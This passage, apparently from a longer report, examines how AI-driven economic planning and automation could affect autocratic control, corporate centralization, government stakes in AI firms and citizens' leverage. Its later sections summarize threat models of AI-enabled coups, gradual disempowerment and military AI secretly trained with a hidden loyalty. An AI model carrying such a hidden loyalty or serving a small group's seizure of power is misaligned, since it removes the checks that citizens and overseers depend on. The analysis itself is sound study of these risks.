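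Local officials gave the benefit to people on police lists of potential troublemakers, including released prisoners and persistent petitioners. Recipients can expect visits from neighbourhood staff, who check the household's income and can also ask where its members plan to go. Pan calls this "repressive assistance". The visits give officials information about recipients, so the benefit helps officials even if they never withdraw it. *Welfare for Autocrats*, an article in Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious freedom, mentions two recipients from the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. They told Pan they were afraid and wanted to avoid the government's attention.

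According to the abstract of the chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance*, social assistance payments may not reduce protest among the targeted groups on average, but they do deter individuals from particular acts. For instance, an official might use them to persuade one petitioner to stay home during a party congress.

Officials can choose recipients freely partly because most eligible households don't receive the benefit. The South China Morning Post cites a 2012 Chinese study in which 20 to 30 per cent of entitled households received it. Pan found that this selectiveness makes the government look less competent and less legitimate, and can provoke unrest among people it turns away. A poor family that sees a former convict receive the money may conclude that people get it by causing trouble.

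### Blacklists and digital money

China's social credit system is a collection of government records and blacklists, most of them about companies, together with some local experiments. There is no single national score that rises and falls with everything a citizen does, though foreign accounts often describe one. The city of Rongcheng gave residents 1,000 points and adjusted the total for good and bad behaviour, but few places went so far. Since late 2020 the central government has told officials to punish people only on grounds set out in law or in a published national list.

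The courts run the blacklist that affects the most individuals. In late 2023 it named about 8.5 million people who had not obeyed a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. They can't buy plane tickets or seats on most high-speed trains, but they can still take slow trains, rent a flat and buy food, so the list takes away comforts more than necessities. Government critics can also end up on it. A court put the journalist Liu Hu on the list because it was not satisfied with his apology after he lost a defamation case. He found out in 2017, when he tried to book a flight.

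China's digital yuan has raised similar fears because its issuer can restrict how it is spent. In October 2020, Shenzhen gave 50,000 people 200 digital yuan each, which would expire if they did not spend it within about a week. A government could in principle pay wages in money that can be spent on food but not on train tickets to the capital. So far, China has attached conditions mainly to vouchers, subsidies and prepaid cards. People there still make most of their digital payments through Alipay and WeChat, and shops must accept cash.

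Governments can already do much of this with ordinary bank accounts. In December 2020, the exiled Hong Kong politician Ted Hui found that banks had frozen his and his family's accounts after police began investigating him. Programmable money would give governments finer control, such as the ability to block one kind of purchase. It would be far more dangerous if the government also abolished cash, because people would then have no other way to pay.

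Digital records mainly make it easier to find a known dissenter's file and cut off that one person. Stalin's government depended on managers to evict workers they might want to keep, whereas a ration card linked to a database could be shut off without a manager's help. But someone still has to report a worker's absence, and records only identify dissenters whose dissent has been recorded. The Maisanta program was useful because millions of people had signed their names. Computers also don't fill the state's warehouses or close a black market. If a list wrongly includes many loyal people, *o* in the formula rises and they have less reason to stay loyal.

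Officials in Zhengzhou used such records against protesters in June 2022. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen their customers' savings, and depositors were travelling to the city to demand their money. During the pandemic, people needed a green health code on their phones to enter buildings or use public transport. Officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, although none were infected. This met all four conditions, and at first it worked, because people with red codes could not move around the city.

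But the depositors compared their phones and told journalists, and even commentators who usually supported the government were outraged. The city had to discipline five officials. In July about a thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway. Unidentified men beat some of them, but the next day the authorities announced that they would begin repaying the savings.

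## Would firms centralize too, and would rulers let them keep control?

Companies already plan internally. The headquarters of a café chain decides what each branch sells, and the branches do not bid against one another for milk. If AI made this kind of planning work on a much larger scale, a few companies might gain much economic control without any ruler seizing it. Rulers would then have to decide whether to take that control from them.

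### Who should own the cafés?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom might run a café. No contract can cover everything that may happen, so headquarters cannot simply pay a manager for the effort she puts into learning what her neighbourhood likes. She puts in as much effort as her share of the gain justifies, and that share depends partly on who owns the café.

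The model divides gains by the Shapley value, a standard rule that gives each of the three what their arrival would add to the business, averaged over every order in which they could join. In half of the orders, a manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone, because in the model the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. In a sixth she joins only headquarters, and in a third she joins both headquarters and the other manager. Her reward for extra effort is therefore half of what it would add if she worked alone, plus a sixth of what it would add with only headquarters, plus a third of what it would add with everyone.

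The part she earns with everyone is the same whoever owns the cafés. Suppose an extra hour of her effort adds 6 when she and headquarters run her café together, and a fifth of that, 1.2, when she runs it alone. If she owns the café, she gets half of 1.2 plus a sixth of 6, or 1.6, on top of that part. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to run alone, but she and headquarters can use both cafés together, and coordinating them multiplies the 6 by λ. She then gets a sixth of 6λ, which is λ, so she tries harder under central ownership if λ is above 1.6.

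Let α be the fraction that a manager can achieve alone, 0.2 in this example. Central ownership produces more in total if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to put in effort when it owns the cafés, and that extra effort can make central ownership better even when the condition fails. If a manager could do just as well alone, α is 1 and λ would have to be above 4.

The three parties in the model choose the owner together, so they pick whatever arrangement produces the most. But a ruler who seizes a company needs nobody's agreement, and he may prefer a larger share of a smaller total.

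### What AI changes in the model

The model represents Hayek's objection to planning as knowledge that a manager cannot hand over. If only she knows how to run her café profitably, headquarters gains nothing from owning it without her. When headquarters works with only one manager, the other café is useless without its own manager, so there is nothing to coordinate. Taking a manager's café away only weakens her incentive, so local ownership always produces more.

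AI could reverse this by recording what she knows. A shopkeeper once knew from experience which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, and Walmart can now predict this from its sales records. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

The same technology might help the managers instead. If anyone could buy software containing a big chain's expertise, the owner of a single café could achieve more alone, and α would rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also spread outwards, but they still expect central ownership to prevail where businesses depend heavily on one another.

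Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. Suppose there are *N* similar managers and headquarters can handle only *K* of their businesses at a time. Central ownership is then better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100. More computing power therefore makes central ownership attractive even when coordination adds fairly little.

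The formula uses the same λ for every business, but a bakery and a steelworks would probably gain much less from a common headquarters than two bakeries would. The model therefore supports bigger chains more strongly than it supports one company that runs everything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, for example where a distant computer would react too slowly or where the law requires a human professional.

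### Biscuits, satellites and market shares

Some companies centralized this way long before today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its system was generating orders for each store automatically.

American retailing has also become much more concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invest heavily in information technology have grown more than others, mainly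 in sales rather than staff.

Most of this evidence predates powerful AI and concerns databases and satellite links. It also doesn't establish that the technology caused the growth, because successful companies can afford more computers. A large company may still let its managers decide a great deal, so market share is an imperfect measure of central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do mention one business run by AI, a small shop where Anthropic let a language model make every key decision. The shop failed to make a profit in 2025, but later models are far more capable.

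### One company for everything

Dai (2019) considers the most extreme case of centralization in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, posted on 7 June 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

Dai observes that companies stop growing at a certain size. Growth brings savings, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, because employees have aims of their own. They hide mistakes and compete for promotion, and the company has to pay others to check on them. If every worker were a copy of one AI that did what the chief executive intended, nearly all of these costs would disappear and the company could keep growing. *What fully automated firms will look like* makes a similar argument about Google, where copies of the chief executive, Sundar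 Pichai, would replace 30,000 middle managers.

Dai also expected monopolies in different industries to gain by merging. Suppose a steel monopoly makes a ton of steel for 100 and charges 150. A carmaker for whom one more ton is worth 120 will not buy it, so the economy misses a gain of 20. A company that owned both businesses would charge its car division 100, and the division would use the steel. If such mergers continued, copies of one AI would eventually run the whole economy. Dai thought some governments might foresee this and nationalize everything under a single AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader. They might then outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

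Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that coordination is costly even among people who want the same thing. He had worked in large companies whose plans were too complicated for him to understand. He later agreed that conflicting aims were the larger problem. He also objected that monopolies often want to merge now but the law stops them, so one AI could take over the economy only if the government let it. Dai first answered that competition between countries would erode such laws. He then conceded that pressure from voters who fear concentrated power would remain.

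Dai cites Western support for central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to win. This is a poor precedent because the Western governments that feared being overtaken did not adopt central planning. Dai's argument also requires AI systems that reliably do what the chief executive intends, which no developer can yet guarantee.

### Easier to seize or harder to refuse

A ruler could take over five giant companies more easily than millions of small ones. Stalin needed years of violence to bring 25 million peasant households under control, whereas Putin's government broke up Yukos through a few arrests and a tax claim. A company run by AI might be even easier to seize. Chávez lost the skills of the 18,000 oil workers he dismissed, but a ruler who seized an AI-run company would keep the programs that did its work, as long as he got hold of the computers and found someone to operate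 them.

But a company with no competitors is hard to replace. The Nazi state could pressure IG Farben by backing its competitors. A government whose tax office, hospitals and army all relied on one company's AI could not do that quickly, so the company could demand a great deal in return for keeping the systems running.

A merger between the last few companies might therefore worry a ruler more than earlier mergers did. In Guriev and Sonin's model, a strong ruler can rob one oligarch with the other's support, but if the oligarchs merged their businesses, he would have no other oligarch to support him. A ruler who expected this would have a reason to block the merger, or to take over one of the companies while he still could.

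Companies can also gain power over a government gradually. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to lobbying and to the growing influence AI companies have over what people read, through search results and summaries. They think the danger depends more on whether anyone can hold the people in charge to account than on centralization.

It can be hard to tell whether a government is controlling a company or serving it. On 23 November 2026 Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after he lost the post in a scandal. Trump had called for his return. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a report that the president joined the board meeting by phone. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

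The government had this influence without owning any part of Nvidia. But Huang is close to Trump and got his job back, and Trump has pushed for American technology companies to get more access to the Chinese market. Trump also owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

### The American government's shares

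By November 2026 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, had counted 41 companies in which the US government had acquired shares, had a deal pending, or had obtained rights to buy shares later during Trump's second term (Cato Institute, *Government Ownership Dashboard*, 2026; CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, put the total invested as of July at $26.7 billion across 30 deals.

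The largest stake is in Intel, the chipmaker. On 7 August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive to resign. Fifteen days later Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9 per cent stake for $8.9 billion, including $5.7 billion from grants that the previous administration had awarded it. Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* describes a shareholder's lawsuit alleging that officials pressured the company. The suit cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned that refusing could have consequences he could not predict.

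The Intel stake gives the government little formal power, because the government has no seat on the board and must usually vote as the board recommends. The government has more say at US Steel, where its "golden share" carries no ordinary financial interest but lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A 1 per cent stake similarly gave a Chinese state fund a director at a ByteDance subsidiary.

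Companies can sometimes refuse a government takeover. The Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* recounts a Reuters report that the Commerce Department sought 51 per cent of Pure Lithium in July 2026. The company refused to give up control and offered 9.9 per cent.

Officials say the government's stakes protect national security and secure supplies of chips and minerals, partly to reduce dependence on China. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, called the Intel deal "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", which is a state-owned investment fund. None of these aims requires the government to set output targets for the whole economy.

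The legal basis for these stakes is uncertain. Congress has clearly authorized only one of the agencies involved, the Development Finance Corporation, to buy shares, and it designed that power for investments abroad. The Commerce Department arranged the deals with 27 of the 41 companies, often relying on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories but does not expressly allow the department to take stock. Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

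Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and some of them want to investigate the Trump administration's stakes in companies, but they may not want to abolish them. Schatz (2026), in *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies*, reports that progressives are considering how a future Democratic president could use such stakes for climate and labour policy.

### Plans for public ownership of AI laboratories

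The most ambitious bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent dividend could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

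Sanders wants control as well as money. A seven-member commission would use the shares' votes to block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commission could restrain both companies and presidents if it stayed independent, but a president who won it over would gain great influence over every large AI company.

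Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders that he supported the principle but not the 50 per cent, according to Euronews (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* describes his alternative, in which each leading laboratory would give up 5 per cent. Trump has spoken of a "partnership" with the public. When TIME asked him about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake as of July.

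A company might welcome a small government stake. Fortune (2026) argues that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout. A government that owned part of OpenAI would also have a financial reason to favour it over competitors and regulate it lightly, so public ownership could increase the company's influence over the state.

Other writers want full nationalization. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, hope that public ownership would make AI models serve democratic values instead of profits. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, predicts nationalization because the AI laboratories might owe more in damages than private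 investors could bear. TechRadar's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO* notes that he has a commercial interest in saying so, since Palantir benefits when businesses rely less on those laboratories.

These proposals are weak evidence that viable planning would tempt rulers to centralize control. Their supporters want to share wealth, reduce danger or rescue companies, and none of the proposals depends on AI being able to plan an economy. But they suggest that the wealth and power of AI companies can attract state control for other reasons.

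American law would make outright seizure difficult. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, so courts might have to decide whether Sanders's bill imposes a tax or takes property without paying for it. Precedent also limits what a president can seize alone. In 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and he returned them. That ruling would be more useful to a company that refused to hand over its shares than to one that signed an agreement under pressure, as Intel's shareholder alleges Intel did.

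## What would AI planning do to citizens' leverage and to how long regimes last?

Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, because neither he nor the owners could make steel without steelworkers. A better planning system could have calculated how much steel the mills should produce, but it would not have helped him keep the workers from walking out.

Ordinary people would lose much more of this kind of leverage if AI automated their work than if it took over economic planning. AI planning would replace officials like Gosplan's, who set targets for steel, while automation would replace the workers who make it. A country could have either without the other, though writers on AI and power often treat them as one change.

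### What citizens could still withhold

In the earlier invented example, the economy produced 100 units a year, of which the ruler took 30 under a market and 40 under viable planning. If a general strike stopped all production for a month, he would lose a twelfth of his yearly take, which is 2.5 units under the market and 3.3 under the plan. If machines could produce 90 per cent of output without people, he would lose only 0.25 or 0.33 units. So planning alone slightly increases the ruler's loss from a general strike, because he takes more of what people produce, but automation cuts that loss to a tenth.

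| What citizens can do | AI plans, people work | AI works, markets allocate | AI plans and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Strong if many join, but strikers risk food and housing | Weak | Weak |
| Refuse taxes | Hardly possible, since the state pays the wages | Only owners pay enough to matter | Hardly possible |
| Work slowly | Depends on how closely the state watches | Weak | Weak |
| Emigrate | Costs the ruler workers until he closes the border | Costs him little unless owners take their capital | Costs him little |
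| Disobey orders as soldiers | Unchanged | Lost only if machines replace soldiers | Lost only if machines replace soldiers |

If AI plans but people still do the work, the state employs almost everyone, so a dispute at one workplace can quickly become a dispute with the government, as a shipyard strike did in Poland in 1980. A planning system could weaken small strikes by moving orders from a striking factory to others, but this would not work if most factories stopped. Strikers would also risk losing their food and housing as well as their wages, since the ruler would control all three.

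It is harder to judge how much leverage people would keep from being able to work slowly. Planning could be viable only if the ruler had found a way to make people work about as hard as they do for private employers. If he does this with good pay, they can slow down again when he cuts it, but if he uses AI to compare each worker with thousands of others in the same job, they lose most of this leverage.

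Emigration would still hurt a ruler who needs workers. East Germany, for example, lost nearly 3 million people in the twelve years before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Soldiers could also disobey as easily as before, because using AI to allocate ammunition would not make conscripts more willing to fire at a crowd.

If AI does the work and markets allocate what it produces, a ruler has little reason to stop people from leaving, but they may have nowhere to go. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, points out that countries admit immigrants mainly for the economic value of their work. People who own land or shares would have more leverage, because they would pay much of the tax and could move money abroad or give it to an opposition party.

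A ruler with both kinds of AI would not need the owners either. Soviet managers protected absentees because they were short of workers, but this ruler could cut off anyone's rations without losing output. He would depend mainly on the people who ran and guarded the machines.

### How automation could undermine democracy

The best-known arguments about AI and concentrated power are mostly about automation. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021) starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they become less afraid of redistribution and more afraid of revolt. Industrialization made redistribution less threatening because a car factory is harder to divide than a landed estate, manufacturers could threaten to build elsewhere, and factory owners benefited from educated workers. It also made revolt a greater threat, since crowded cities, mass armies and long supply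 chains gave ordinary people more ways to cause trouble.

Automation could reverse this. Strikes and draft refusal would no longer give citizens leverage, and machines might suppress protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since a majority living on welfare payments might vote for much more redistribution. On this view, democracy flourishes in the period between industrialization and automation.

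Garfinkel adds that nearly all states were dictatorships for five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about two centuries. If people and states still exist in a thousand years, he thinks there is about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies. The historical argument can't support a number that precise, because something that has lasted two centuries may soon die out or last much longer. Witch-hunting spread across early modern Europe and died out within about two centuries, while Christianity has lasted two thousand years.

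Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies arose and doubts that elites gave up power mainly because they feared armed citizens. He finds more evidence that they did so because they needed soldiers, since most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. If he is right, a state that replaced its conscripts with drones would lose one of the main reasons states have had to share power.

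*The Intelligence Curse* argues that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in charge. Once AI brings in the revenue, schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that does not need educated workers has less reason to pay those teachers. People without wages then find it harder to make demands.

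*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens could lose their leverage without anyone trying to seize power. Citizens influence the state by voting, but also because it cannot run without their work, taxes and willingness to obey. A police officer can ignore an unjust order, and a government that mistreats soldiers' families may lose the army. Competition pushes states and companies to replace people with AI, which removes these checks on the state one by one. Companies that profit from the change can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain them.

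*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of deliberate seizures of power. It starts from the fact that a coup has always needed many people's cooperation. If each member of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of betraying it, twenty plotters have a 36 per cent chance of keeping the secret, and three have an 86 per cent chance. If AI did the work of the other seventeen, a small group could attempt a coup that most soldiers would refuse to carry out.

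Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. It describes how military AI could be designed to be loyal to one official, secretly trained by its makers to have a hidden loyalty, or taken over by hackers. Power could also become concentrated, according to the profile, if a few companies became rich enough to bypass governments or if people lost the ability to find out what was happening. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar says she does not expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagines candidates competing to offer the largest state payments while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

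The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to work in person. In the nineteenth century, motors replaced muscles, and electric communication made human judgement more useful over long distances. As a result, far more people got jobs processing information in the twentieth century, and this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can do those jobs, so fewer people could run larger organisations.

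This argument bears more directly on central planning than the others do, because many networkers allocate resources. They have also been able to resign, leak documents or carry out orders slowly. But nurses and bus drivers could still strike, so replacing only the networkers would leave other workers with considerable leverage.

### What planning adds

None of these scenarios needs a central plan. *The Intelligence Curse* expects prices to survive unless a single AI does all the economic planning, because many separate owners would still have to trade. Von Knebel is unusual in separating AI that helps autocrats process information and make decisions from AI that replaces workers and soldiers. He concludes that large-scale automation and rising inequality are the greatest threats to democracy.

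Planning would matter mainly because it would replace separate private owners with the state. In an automated market economy, three rival AI companies might each want courts that protected them from the other two, and one might support an opposition party. The companies could also agree to divide the country among themselves, so private ownership wouldn't guarantee either outcome. But if the state were the only owner, an opposition would have no company to turn to for support.

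*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption is doubtful because workers and soldiers would not all become dispensable at once. People who had lost their jobs could still vote, and the soldiers sent to control them might sympathize with them. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks economic growth and democratic governments' capacity to respond could reduce the harm. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people, including most of today's elites, would want to stop extreme concentration of power. To stop it, they would have to notice it and act before automation took away their means of doing so.

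### Lessons from oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be worse governed. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies provided a share similar to oil's in those two countries, a government would need ordinary taxpayers much less.

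But oil money does not always make a government neglect its people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

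Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how threatened each ruler felt. Sultan Qaboos came to power in Oman in 1970, during a Marxist-led rebellion, and he had good reason to win people over with clinics and schools. This makes the analogy more worrying, because he might have spent less on welfare if automated police could have defeated the rebels cheaply.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak institutions and civil conflict, including an influential 2001 study by Michael Ross. But comparing countries with one another can mislead, because many oil states are in the Middle East and were autocratic before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in 2011 by following each country over a long period, in some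 cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil from foreign companies. This fits Mahdavi's finding that rulers last longer when the state runs the wells. Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, and trace the apparently worldwide curse to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. The evidence that oil helps existing autocracies survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* itself cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but not those that were already fairly democratic.

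Norway had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it discovered oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This suggests that democracies could survive, at least for some decades, if their governments stopped depending on taxpayers. But Norwegians still work, staff the police and serve in the army, so we can learn little from Norway about a country that doesn't need its people to do any of these things.

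Oil workers can also have great leverage. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and by the end of December the country's oil exports had stopped. The Shah left Iran in January. A government that relied on AI revenue might likewise have little to fear from most citizens but a great deal to fear from the technicians who kept the power stations and data centres running, until machines could do their jobs.

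### Facial recognition and protest in China

AI already helps an autocracy that relies on markets. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined facial recognition in China, using 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts (ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*). It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

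A city that buys cameras after a protest may also hire more police, so fewer later protests would not prove that the cameras worked. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest whatever the police are doing. Suppose a dry weekend raises the chance of a protest from 2 to 6 per cent in a city with little facial recognition, but only from 2 to 4 per cent in a city with a lot of it. The study found a difference of this kind, which suggests that the technology prevents some protests.

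The 2021 version of *AI-tocracy* reports that the companies that won the contracts then innovated more, for commercial customers as well as the government. Repression therefore did not slow this industry. Government contracts can give a company money and many pictures of faces to train its software on.

These results concern protests, and a regime can face fewer protests without lasting longer. The unrest counts also come from news reports, which may miss unrest where surveillance frightens journalists. Surveillance did not stop large protests against pandemic lockdowns in several Chinese cities in November 2022. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks, but the disease was already spreading fast and the lockdowns were expensive, so the protests may not have been the only reason.

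Facial recognition may give a ruler a reason not to centralize economic control, because it makes him safer while private companies run the economy.

### What ends dictatorships

Viable planning would remove few of the dangers that have brought dictators down. The table gives all of Svolik's figures for the 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally after the Second World War. The last column is a judgement about what planning could do without automation.

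| How the dictator fell | Number | Share | Would viable planning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | Mostly not, and centralizing could provoke one |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Sometimes, by making people dependent on the state |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% | Sometimes, for the same reason |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | No |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Sometimes, if it paid for a stronger army |

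Suppose a ruler's yearly risk is 0.10 and divides between these causes in the same proportions. If economic control prevented every uprising and all public pressure, his risk would fall to 0.08 and his expected time in power would rise from ten years to about twelve and a half. Preventing every coup would reduce the risk to 0.03 and give him about thirty-one years. Control could cut the risk to 0.06, as the earlier example assumed, only if it also prevented many coups.

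This calculation treats the causes as separate, but they often occur together. In Egypt in 2011, the generals pushed Hosni Mubarak out after weeks of mass protest. A ruler who made protest impossible might therefore avoid some coups too.

The table also counts the fall of individual rulers, while regime durability concerns the whole ruling group. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, but their party stayed in power for another quarter of a century. Even when the ruling group falls, another dictatorship often replaces it, as happened in about half of all regime changes in autocracies since 1946, according to Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014).

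A dictator's death seldom ends his regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. 80,000 Hours worries that AI could go on pursuing a dead ruler's aims indefinitely. Such an AI might do more to stop the regime from changing than to keep it alive, since Deng's reforms in China and the Doi Moi reforms in Vietnam both began soon after an old leader died.

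Economic failure usually works through the other causes, by making officers discontented or leading people to protest, so the table does not list it separately. Viable planning would reduce this danger for rulers who already have command economies. With it, the Soviet slowdown might have been milder, and Gorbachev might have seen less need for reform. But a dictator with a market economy does not have the inefficiency of a command economy to remove, so any extra security would have to come from control.

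Even a perfect plan could not replace a lost patron or prevent sanctions, as Cuba's experience in the 1990s shows. Such a plan might help a regime compete militarily. Hadshar tells Qureshi that rival states helped end both Nazi Germany, by conquest, and the Soviet Union, by outperforming it. A regime with no rivals left could last much longer, and so could several regimes that used AI to enforce a permanent agreement to leave one another alone. She admits nobody knows whether such an agreement is technically possible. Both scenarios assume much more than workable planning.

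AI could also shorten a ruler's time in power by making coups easier. A thief who stole the commands for a thousand drones would not have to persuade a thousand soldiers, as a general does. *The Intelligence Curse* notes that fewer people would have to agree before an army acted, but that whoever controlled the army could write stricter permissions into its software, which would make coups harder. It leaves open which effect would be stronger.

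### Bad information and lost inventions

Autocrats may misunderstand their own countries even with excellent computers. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 article in Foreign Affairs, that machine learning could make this worse. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the algorithm learns only from what they are willing to show, and no free press or election corrects the resulting errors.

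For example, suppose 40 people in a town of 100 are unhappy with the government, but only 10 of them dare to say so online, while all 60 contented people post freely. A program that counts posts will estimate that 14 per cent of the town is unhappy. If the ruler then does less to please people, the true number may rise without changing the estimate.

A ruler could reduce the error with anonymous surveys, provided that people believed they were anonymous. Even with a very good plan for steel, he might still misjudge public anger, because people hide their anger to avoid arrest, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring a furnace's output. This objection is therefore stronger against the idea that AI would make regimes last than against the idea that AI could plan production.

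Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that centralized systems are good at improving what already exists but bad at finding something new. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into better processes. Japan fell behind once the most important inventions were in software. The Soviet Union built Zelenograd, a centrally directed city for electronics, while Silicon Valley had many competing companies that could try ideas their rivals thought foolish.

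He sees the same danger in China, where officials increasingly favour politically reliable companies and provinces experiment less. Officials with patent targets to meet, for instance, flooded the registries with patents of little value.

The efficiency penalty could return this way after planning had removed it. If a planned economy started level with its rivals but grew by 2 per cent a year while they grew by 3, its output would be about 18 per cent below theirs after twenty years and 25 per cent below after thirty. A ruler who expected only ten more years in power might not care, but his successors would inherit a weaker country.

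Some of Frey's evidence about AI is out of date. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of abstract puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5 per cent for that model on the first version of the test. His historical argument does not depend on that score, but the Chinese facial-recognition companies show that innovation can continue under an autocrat, at least where he orders what the market also demands. If AI could also do the research, a central laboratory might run thousands of competing experiments, though a ruler would still have to tolerate results he disliked.

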